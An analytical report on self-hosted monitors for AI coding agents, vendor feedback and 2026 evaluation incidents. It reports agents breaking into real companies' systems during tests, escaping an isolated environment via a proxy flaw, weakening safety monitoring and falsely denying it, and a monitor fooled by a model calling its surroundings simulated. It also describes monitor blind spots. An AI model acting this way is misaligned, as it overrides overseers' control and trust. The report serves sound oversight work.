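- **Replace the models.** Apollo offers to integrate self-hosted models for enterprise customers. The lab would need replacements for triage, the gateway, session summaries and Deep Review, which reads whole sessions later and can't block anything. It would also have to replace the backup models that Watcher calls when a provider's content filter refuses a request.
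- **Redirect the calls.** Two parts of the server contact grading models, and both need the new internal address. An internal address doesn't help if the machine behind it forwards the text to an outside provider.
- **Check the output format.** The gateway and Deep Review expect answers in a fixed structure. A model that doesn't keep to it, on a system that doesn't enforce it, produces only errors.
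- **Handle sign-in internally.** That means using the lab's own proxy instead of WorkOS.
- **Turn off Slack alerts.** By default they include summaries, and they can contain file paths and parts of commands.

The lab could then block all other outgoing connections from the server and import updates through its mirror.

None of this is especially difficult for an AI lab, which has plenty of models and people who know how to run them, but Apollo warns that other models may impair the monitor's performance. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on the same 2,904 agent sessions with the same severity rubrics, and found that some models were systematically harsher than others. A session that gets a 6 from one model may therefore get a 4 or an 8 from another. A lab that swapped the model and kept the same threshold could let harmful actions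 through or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

The most capable replacement would often be the lab's own best model, but that may be the same model that runs the agents. Apollo recommends using models from more than one developer because models have different blind spots. In its experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models can be too trusting of their own reasoning. A lab could instead use an open-weight model from another developer, though it might be less capable. Apollo could then download the same model, run its tests and recommend a threshold without receiving anything from the lab. With an unreleased model, Apollo would have to give the lab its test cases, or they would need an enclave.

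### Supporting many installations

Self-hosting also creates work for the vendor. Apollo Research's *Self-hosting* lists instructions for a single server, for Amazon's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Other instructions cover company gateways that route requests to AI models, and managed fleets of Mac and Linux computers. Apollo Research also documents how to run the client inside containers and how to protect it from an untrusted container. A customer can choose between two sign-in modes, two kinds of database, two sources for the images and two main ways to run the server. These choices allow 16 combinations, not counting coding agents and client versions.

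Apollo has to do some setup for each customer. It must give the customer's exact Amazon account role permission to download the images, unless the customer uses a mirror, and it must run a separate sign-in environment for each customer that chooses WorkOS. When something breaks, Apollo's engineers can't look at the server themselves, so the customer can run a script that collects error logs and settings but leaves out session content. Apollo Research's *Operations* advises customers to review every file before sharing it, because the automatic removal of passwords isn't perfect.

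Transluce, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November agreement, makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents have done. Transluce's *Self-hosting* states that the organisation doesn't generally support self-hosted installations and puts its engineering effort into its hosted service, though enterprise buyers and customers with sensitive data can contact the team to arrange a deployment. A frontier lab would probably get one if it asked. But a small vendor that builds a special version for one lab then has to maintain it, which takes engineers away from improving the product for everyone else.

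### What a monitor of actions can't observe

Watcher can block only what passes through its hooks, even when it is installed perfectly. If an agent starts a script, the monitor can evaluate the command and any code it has received, but no hook intercepts further instructions that the script downloads while running. The default rules also approve file reads and web searches without grading them, although a search query can leak a short secret outside the lab.

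In Apollo's tests, monitors did better with more of the session to read, but long transcripts were slow and expensive to process. Apollo considers it reasonable to leave out the results of earlier commands, which make up most of the text. The transcript then shows that an agent opened a web page but not what the page contained, so the monitor may have to detect a prompt injection from the agent's later behaviour.

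Other failures involve no dangerous action. An agent can claim to have tested something it didn't, or steer a research project towards a wrong conclusion through a series of ordinary edits. Apollo leaves such cases to its slower reviews of whole-session transcripts. These reviews can use more capable models but happen after the actions have run.

Those reviews also depend on what the agent writes down. Watcher records conversations, commands and results, but has no access to the model's internal activity. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. To look for intentions that a model doesn't write down, a lab would need a probe or another tool that reads activations.

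## What the vendor can no longer see, and how to recover some of it

A self-hosted Watcher server sends Apollo no usage data, error reports or other telemetry, according to Apollo Research. The information that would show how well the monitor works stays on the customer's machines:

- transcripts of the agents' sessions
- the grading models' scores and explanations
- each decision to allow, deny or escalate an action
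- status reports from each client, including whether it is blocking actions and whether someone has paused grading
- an audit log of who read other people's sessions and who changed the organisation's settings

This is a large part of the appeal for a lab, but it also means Apollo can't tell how well its product works there unless the lab tells it.

### What the vendor loses

The hardest information to replace is which harmful actions the live monitor missed. A vendor that stores its customers' sessions could, with their permission, have a slower and more capable model reread them to find those actions. Watcher's Deep Review can do something similar on a self-hosted server, but only the customer sees what it finds.

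The vendor also can't tell when a threshold stops working. A new grading model may need a different threshold. The vendor probably has the most experience choosing thresholds, but it may not know that the lab has changed the model.

The vendor may learn of new kinds of failure late, because labs use their models internally before anyone else does and their staff are likely to meet new misbehaviour first. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give an idea of how much this could matter. They trained small detectors to recognise lies told by four open-weight language models. Given one lie and one honest reply, the best-equipped detectors ranked the lie as more suspicious 99% of the time when it was a type they had been trained on, and 67% of the time when it was a new type. Guessing would give 50%. More training examples of the old type tended to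 make the detectors slightly worse on new ones. A monitor that follows written instructions may adapt better than these detectors did, but the vendor still has to know what to put in the instructions.

Finally, the vendor can say little in public about how the monitor performs in real use. Apollo Research can publish that Watcher caught 93% of severe actions in Apollo's own tests. It also says that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful actions Watcher caught. If the total includes self-hosted customers, they must have reported their usage to Apollo.

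The lab still has all this information and may use it better than the vendor could. Its staff can ask a researcher what an agent was supposed to be doing, while a vendor reading the transcript would have to guess. A lab with a good monitoring team might therefore lose little by keeping the information from the vendor. The vendor's other customers would lose more, because they wouldn't benefit from what the lab had learned.

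### Why a count of alerts isn't enough

The least revealing thing a lab could send the vendor is the number of alerts. Consider a million actions, ten of them severe, and a monitor with 93% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The expected number of alerts is

10 × 0.93 + 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 9 + 500 = 509.

If recall falls to 50%, it becomes

10 × 0.50 + 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5 + 500 = 505.

The monitor now misses five severe actions instead of about one, but the number of alerts has fallen by four, or less than 1%. Chance would typically change the count by about 22 from one batch of a million actions to the next, so the vendor can't infer anything from this drop.

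Waiting for more data doesn't help much. The vendor would need about 110 million actions before the drop was twice the random variation. That is almost four months at a million actions a day, and it assumes that the false positive rate stays exactly constant. A fall in that rate from 0.05% to 0.0496% would produce the same drop.

The vendor would learn more if the lab also reported how many alerts its reviewers had confirmed as severe. That number would fall from about nine to five. But the vendor couldn't tell whether the monitor had got worse or the agents had behaved better. A monitor that catches 93% of ten severe actions and one that catches 50% of 19 would both produce about nine confirmed alerts.

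Alert counts are more useful for detecting a rise in false alarms. If the false positive rate doubled, the total would rise to about 1,009, and the vendor would notice immediately.

### Sending back numbers, tests and samples

A lab can give the vendor more than a count in several ways, which differ in what they reveal and who does the work.

| Remedy | What the vendor learns | What the lab reveals | Main cost |
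|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly statistics | Changes in scores, false alarms and settings | Roughly how much it uses agents | Agreeing on what to count |
| Seeded test cases | Recall on failures the vendor already knows about | How well its monitoring works | Writing new cases |
| Labelled samples | Why the monitor misjudged real actions | Whatever the samples contain | Labelling and removing secrets |
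| Support bundles | Why the software failed | Error logs and settings | Checking each file before release |
| Outside staff at the lab | Whatever the terms allow them to see and report | Potentially a great deal | Supervision and negotiation |

The lab could easily produce weekly statistics with Watcher. Even after a customer deletes a session's contents, the server keeps a record of when each action happened, what Watcher decided and the scores behind the decision. The lab could use these records to count how many actions received each score from 1 to 10. It could also report how many clients were blocking actions, only recording them, or paused. Watcher deletes most client reports after eight days, so a weekly summary could include their data before they are deleted.

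Thirty such numbers at 32 bits each come to 960 bits a week, which over a year is enough for about 1,000 words of English. This rate exceeds the tightest egress limits discussed earlier but is a tiny fraction of a megabyte a day. The vendor could see that a new grading model was harsher than the old one, or that someone had paused grading on half the machines. It probably couldn't see that the scores of ten severe actions had dropped from 8 to 5, because thousands of ordinary actions might also score 5.

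To measure recall, the vendor needs actions that it already knows are harmful. It could give the lab 20 recorded sessions, each containing a severe action, and the lab could report how many the monitor flagged. A monitor with 93% recall will flag at least 17 of them about 95% of the time, while one with 50% recall will do so about one time in 800. So 20 sessions are enough to detect the collapse in recall that the alert count didn't show, but distinguishing 93% recall from 88% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 200.

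These tests reveal nothing about the lab's real work, and their result is a single number. They are probably the most worthwhile remedy for a vendor that trusts the lab to run them honestly. But unless the tests run in an enclave, the lab sees the cases, so the vendor has to keep writing new ones. And the vendor can test only for failures it has thought of.

Labelled samples of real actions can reveal failures that the vendor hasn't thought of, if the lab chooses them well. A random sample is nearly useless for finding misses. If five of a million actions are severe, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing any of them. The lab would do better to sample actions that scored just below the threshold. This finds severe actions that the monitor narrowly missed, but not those that scored far below the threshold, such as one that scored 1.

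A sample of alerts would instead help the vendor reduce false alarms, which would make the lab less likely to turn the monitor off. In the example with 93% recall, 100 alerts would contain about two severe actions and 98 false alarms. The vendor would learn almost nothing from them about the severe actions the monitor missed.

Support bundles, which are for repairing the software, leave out both the sessions and Watcher's audit log, so Apollo's engineers may see an odd setting without learning who changed it or when.

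### The nuclear classifier

Real samples are the most informative thing a lab can release, and the riskiest. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found a partial substitute when they developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025.

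The NNSA wasn't a vendor, and Anthropic built the classifier itself. But the two had the same problem as a vendor and a lab. The agency knew what a dangerous conversation looked like and couldn't share all of that knowledge, while Anthropic had the conversations and wanted to protect its users' data. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they worked around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
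2. The agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive, and kept other information secret.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
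5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If it used exactly 300, only about 81 were harmless, and zero false alarms in a sample that size is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. So the test was too small to show that false alarms would be rare in real use.

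When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as being about current events. The classifier also caught prompts from members of Anthropic's testing team who didn't know it was running.

All the evidence about live performance comes from Anthropic. The NNSA received results on artificial prompts, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention the agency checking real traffic. The agency could therefore help correct the classifier's mistakes on artificial prompts, but could not look for the surprises Anthropic found in real conversations.

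A lab could use the same method to tell a vendor about those surprises. When its reviewers find something the monitor missed, they could write an artificial case with the same pattern and none of the secrets. For example, if an agent copied unreleased model code to a public server, the agent in the artificial case might copy a recipe database instead. Writing these cases takes skilled staff, and they may remove the detail that fooled the monitor. They could check by running the new case through the monitor and seeing whether the monitor misses it too.

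### Sending people instead of data

A person working inside the lab can read the original transcript and tell the vendor only what the lab permits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of such permissions. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot to assess whether agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

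METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

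The terms also had several weaknesses, which METR itself lists:

- A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, at any time before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had done so, readers wouldn't know.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
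- METR depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Most of the pilot relied on access to models and information rather than on staff based at the companies. METR also used findings from a separate project, started by an Anthropic employee, in which a researcher was embedded at Anthropic. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

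Terms can be much tighter. When METR's researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face case at OpenAI's offices, they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, as Goyal and colleagues recount. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

After pilot tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, Apollo Research said it was moving primarily to embedded evaluations, which it expects to give a fuller picture of monitoring systems. It wants embedded evaluators to have "employee-equivalent access" and to report publicly. thezvi argues that OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo and three other organisations fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

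Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI told Reuters it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

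A monitor vendor also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to sell its product to the lab. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. Under this rule, a vendor's employees could still work at the lab to improve their monitor, but another organisation would have to evaluate it.

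### The lab's case for saying no

Labs have good reasons to withhold feedback even from a vendor they trust. A list of actions the monitor missed shows how to get past it. Hurel and colleagues warn that evaluation results can reveal a system's known vulnerabilities and defences. A vendor that collected such lists from several labs would be an attractive target for hackers, because one break-in could expose them all.

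The vendor may also work for the lab's competitors, and its staff could carry useful knowledge from one lab to another without copying files or meaning any harm. Reuters reports that labs have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Both measures burden the evaluator, and the first also takes up the lab employees' time.

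These objections are strong for transcripts but much weaker for test scores. A low score could embarrass the lab or encourage an attacker, but it doesn't reveal how to exploit the weakness. A lab would need a better reason than trade secrets to refuse to share even a score with its vendor in confidence.

### How much access to ask for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels cover much more than monitoring, but each includes some information about a lab's safeguards.

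| Level | Access to the model | Information about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Performance figures and the design of filters and monitors |
| AL2 | Grey-box | The classifiers' responses to individual inputs and outputs |
| AL3 | White-box | The classifiers themselves, their thresholds, safety datasets and the lab's analysis of how well its safeguards work |

By default, the vendor of a self-hosted monitor learns less about its own product's performance than an evaluator would at AL1. Charnock and colleagues think labs can clearly provide AL2 access today, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government evaluators classifier scores and details of known vulnerabilities.

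Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, use the same three levels but put more weight on limiting access. They recommend that labs and evaluators:

- agree on common terms and match each type of evaluation to the access it needs
- develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, with evaluators requesting only what their task requires
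- share information about security incidents and update the assessment of risks as evidence comes in

They rate the risk of accidental exposure as high when outsiders receive evaluation data and results, but rank this kind of access among the least risky overall. They base the ratings largely on expert judgement and call for real-world data to test them.

Researchers disagree more directly about whether one kind of access can replace another. Charnock and colleagues say the different kinds don't appear to substitute for one another. For example, a hidden backdoor in a model may be very hard to find from its outputs, even with the full training dataset. They do accept that deeper access or more information can partly make up for a short evaluation. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, so rules should specify all three for each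 task.

Their experiments support both views. Extra queries helped more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. In lie detection, more data nearly made up for the lack of access. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, 3,000 transcripts without internal activity gave a score of 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one layer of activity gave 0.92.

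In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries it made. The experiment used small artificial classifiers, so the comparison with a lab's monitor is loose, but a vendor that receives weekly statistics is in a similar position to the auditor. More statistics can help it measure the monitor if the lab is honest, but a dishonest lab could make them up. To detect that, the vendor would need signed logs from an enclave or someone at the lab who could compare the reports with the original records.

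## Incidents involving outside vendors' software and test environments

In 2026, AI models from four labs broke into real companies' systems while taking security tests built by one outside firm, Irregular. Irregular builds simulated computer networks for models to attack, so that labs can find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. These tests aren't monitors of the kind discussed so far, but they would involve a similar arrangement: an outside firm's software is combined with a lab's unreleased model, and the two companies have to agree on how to set everything up.

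### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Claude was working in Irregular's test environment, or interacting with it, when it gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information.

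Both companies describe the environment as Irregular's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the simulated targets had addresses within Irregular's network. Anthropic says the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. Neither post specifies whose data centre or cloud account held the machines.

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Irregular says it gives some tests controlled internet access because real attackers have it, that settings vary from test to test, and that labs usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. These conditions could help explain the mistake. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's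 setup and assumptions with its customers, so the two companies probably lacked an adequate shared record of which tests were supposed to be online. They haven't published enough to show which company misunderstood the other.

Another mistake made one of the incidents more likely. Irregular's engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. The model's instructions included the correct internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model targeted the real company. Irregular blames human error, and adds that someone can register a matching domain after a test has been written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist interviewed for The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that Irregular never says which explanation applies here. Irregular proposes rechecking names continuously, which mainly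 addresses domains registered later.

Anthropic noticed the three incidents about three months after the earliest one. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

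Anthropic could have found all this much sooner, since it had the transcripts. Irregular argues that such cases are hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Attacking is also the task in these tests, so the logs are full of permitted attacks, which most classifiers flag too. A monitor for these tests therefore has to distinguish allowed targets from forbidden ones. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services.

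### The same environment at other labs

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case. According to OpenAI, its models had also been told they had no internet access, and one of them exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta followed with a similar case in early August. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), Irregular replied that this was the same environment issue Anthropic had already disclosed.

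The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular would not tell reporters whether the problem had affected other clients. In September, Google, another client, confirmed that Gemini had breached three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular had told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need for public disclosure because the model had stopped and done no damage.

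A shared vendor can thus spread one mistake to several labs, but it can also pass on a warning, as Irregular did within days of hearing from Anthropic. A lab that builds all its own test environments avoids sharing a vendor's mistakes but may have to discover each of its own by itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different kind of failure in August. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Their instructions specified which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by another lab's. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) classes this as a failure of authorisation, since no agent escaped its sandbox. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented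 these actions, because the agents used internet access that AISI had given them.

AISI noticed much faster than Anthropic had. The evaluation began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring network traffic may be a better way to detect this kind of incident than reading transcripts, because an unexpected transfer stands out even when the model's commands look like a normal part of the test.

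### What Anthropic now requires of evaluators

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it asks of every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The conditions apply in full when the evaluator uses its own sandbox, agents or testing software:

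- Run each test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- If a test needs the internet, work out with Anthropic whether it is possible to detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.
- Before starting, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. Do this offline, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
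- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as descriptions of the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must know the scope of the exercise, and if a run exceeds it, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

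The rule about phrasing takes little effort to follow and is probably useful. If a model is told there is no internet and then finds a connection, it has reason to think what it found is fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

The monitoring rule is harder to meet, because an evaluator can't monitor an unreleased model's reasoning unless the lab lets it process that reasoning, which labs often withhold. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts in its own tests, and the company could supply its evaluators with something similar. The lab's monitor would then run on an outside firm's machines, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

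Anthropic doesn't say in the post who must verify the sandbox before each run, or whether it will check the evaluator's work. Its contracts may settle this. If they don't, each company could again assume that the other has checked the network.

### Whether the lab's own machines would have been safer

One argument for running Irregular's software on the labs' own machines is that a lab is in a good position to isolate those machines from the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. As part of a security effort that started in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. If someone forgot a setting on such a cluster, the test would be left offline instead of online.

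But the best-known incident of the summer happened on a lab's own machines. The table compares who was responsible for what.

| Case | Supplied the software | Hosted it | Controlled the network | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Irregular | Irregular, by both companies' accounts | Irregular, apparently | Anthropic, by reviewing transcripts |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's tests | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI and Google; Meta has not said |
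| AISI's test | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI, from unusual data transfers |
| Hugging Face break-in | JFrog supplied the flawed component | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face, separately |

According to OpenAI (2026), the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation in a highly isolated environment, though press reports sometimes attribute this incident to Irregular too. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but they could install software packages through a proxy, a program that fetches packages for offline machines. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory (Fortune, 2026), which OpenAI hosted internally. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and exploited it on their way to a machine with internet access. JFrog has since fixed the flaw.

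The Artifactory case is the closest of the 2026 cases to a self-hosted monitor, because Artifactory was an outside firm's program on a lab's machines and the lab's agents could send it requests. A monitor also has to accept data from agents all day, and it has its own internet connection if it calls an outside grading model. Even a lab that hosts the grading model itself can't rule out unknown flaws in the monitor, so it should probably plan for an agent taking over the monitor's server by limiting what else that server can reach.

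Hosting a test also puts the lab's own systems at risk. OpenAI's agents moved through its research environment before they got out. Anthropic's models could not do the same, because the infrastructure for those tests had no access to the company's sensitive systems.

A lab that hosts an outside firm's software can set the network rules, keep complete logs and shut everything down without asking anyone. These advantages might have prevented or shortened the Irregular incidents, but they depend on the lab using them well. When Anthropic scanned recent tests run in its own sandboxes, it found no escapes, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

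Other problems would have remained if the software had run on Anthropic's machines. The fictional company would have had the same unlucky name, and Claude would have received the same prompt. If Irregular had thought a test needed internet access and Anthropic had thought it didn't, someone would still have had to notice the disagreement before opening or closing the connection.

Responsibility can also be unclear within a single company. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked again who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs, complaining that the company's first reply hadn't addressed the question. He also noted that a team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised communication between its agents in late May, but that the company had not escalated it. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could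 have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Although OpenAI owned the machines, logs and models, it lacked a reliable way for people who noticed something odd to alert those who could stop it.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Lab staff could also dismiss correct alerts from a vendor's monitor running on the lab's machines.

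### When the lab's own monitoring fails

Agents can also weaken a monitor that the lab built and runs itself. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

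This risk depends on whether the agents' accounts have permission to change the monitor's settings or disconnect it. The lab sets those permissions, so buying the monitor from an outside firm would not have removed the risk. An outside firm could help by shipping a monitor that refuses changes from any account an agent uses, or that requires a second person to approve them. The lab could still override these safeguards, but an agent would be less likely to do so by accident.

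A monitor can fail without anybody tampering with it. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts from the Irregular incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. But an offline monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed one incident, because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. A second monitor from a different developer might have been less likely to accept the claim, which is one argument for using an outside product, but nobody has published that comparison for these transcripts.

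### Updates that harm the host

Two older cases from ordinary business computing show how an outside firm's software can also harm the company that installs it.

In 2020, the Texas company SolarWinds distributed a compromised update of Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, had broken into SolarWinds and inserted a backdoor while the company's build system assembled the program. SolarWinds then signed the update and released it as usual. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed it. The White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had broken further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first compromised updates went out.

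Monitoring software is a good target for attackers because it can monitor much of a network and customers give it broad permissions. A monitor for AI agents would be at least as attractive, since attackers who compromised a single vendor's updates might gain access to several labs.

Most of the checks described earlier would have missed this attack. The signature was genuine, and a checksum would have matched, because SolarWinds produced both after the attackers had altered the program. An enclave would have correctly attested that the customer was running the vendor's published version. Someone who independently rebuilt the program from its source code could have noticed a difference, because the attackers changed the code only during the build. SolarWinds later redesigned its process to build each release in separate environments and compare the results.

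The backdoor had to contact the attackers over the internet, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA agreed in 2021 that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing connections would have neutralised it. A lab would get the same protection by blocking its monitor's outgoing connections.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion and runs deep inside the operating system. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file of detection settings that crashed Windows machines, many of which needed repair by hand. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

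Many customers had deliberately stayed a version or two behind the latest release of Falcon. This didn't protect them, because the delay applied only to the program. CrowdStrike sent detection settings to all customers at once to respond quickly to new threats.

CrowdStrike has since released these settings in stages, starting with its own machines and a small group of early users, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Microsoft now requires makers of Windows security software to release updates gradually and watch for problems. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and spotted the crashes before going further, about 85,000 devices would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

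A lab with an outside firm's monitor should therefore roll out changes to the rubric, rules and grading model in stages, as well as changes to the program. If it has 1,000 machines running agents, for example, it could update 10, wait two days, update 100 more, wait another two days, and then update the rest. On the first 10, it could run the old and new versions side by side and compare their scores.

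Releasing updates in stages works best for failures that are easy to see. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a new rubric that scores harmful actions too low produces fewer alerts, which may look like an improvement. To catch that, the lab would have to run known harmful cases through the new version at each stage. Even then, a staged release would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation and was designed to blend in with normal traffic.

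Staging also delays improvements. In the example, most of the machines wait four days for each one, even if it closes a gap agents are already exploiting. The lab could keep a faster channel for emergencies, but CrowdStrike's channel for detection settings was roughly that, so urgent updates would still need at least a short trial on a few machines.

### How few cases there are

None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody has published a count of the outside tools that labs have installed without trouble. Irregular's arrangement went badly wrong, but it could be one of ten or one of a thousand. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, said that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. More reassuringly, an initial scan by METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third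 parties during its own evaluations.

The number of failures is disputed. Irregular argues that the labs' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. Woodward replies that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. Counting every victim shows how many organisations suffered a break-in, but an estimate of how often an outside firm's setup goes wrong should probably count the shared misconfiguration once.

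The known cases also might easily have stayed out of public view. The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic's findings led to Irregular's warnings. Google's case became public only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Any incidents that labs didn't look for, or found and didn't disclose, are missing from the record.

The rate of about one run in 23,500 also cannot be applied to everyday work. The models in those runs were instructed to break into something and ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. A coding agent fixing a training script has no such instructions but may have far more access to the lab's systems. Estimating how often an outside monitor would fail in everyday work would require labs to publish how many such tools they run, for how long, and every failure they find, including harmless ones.
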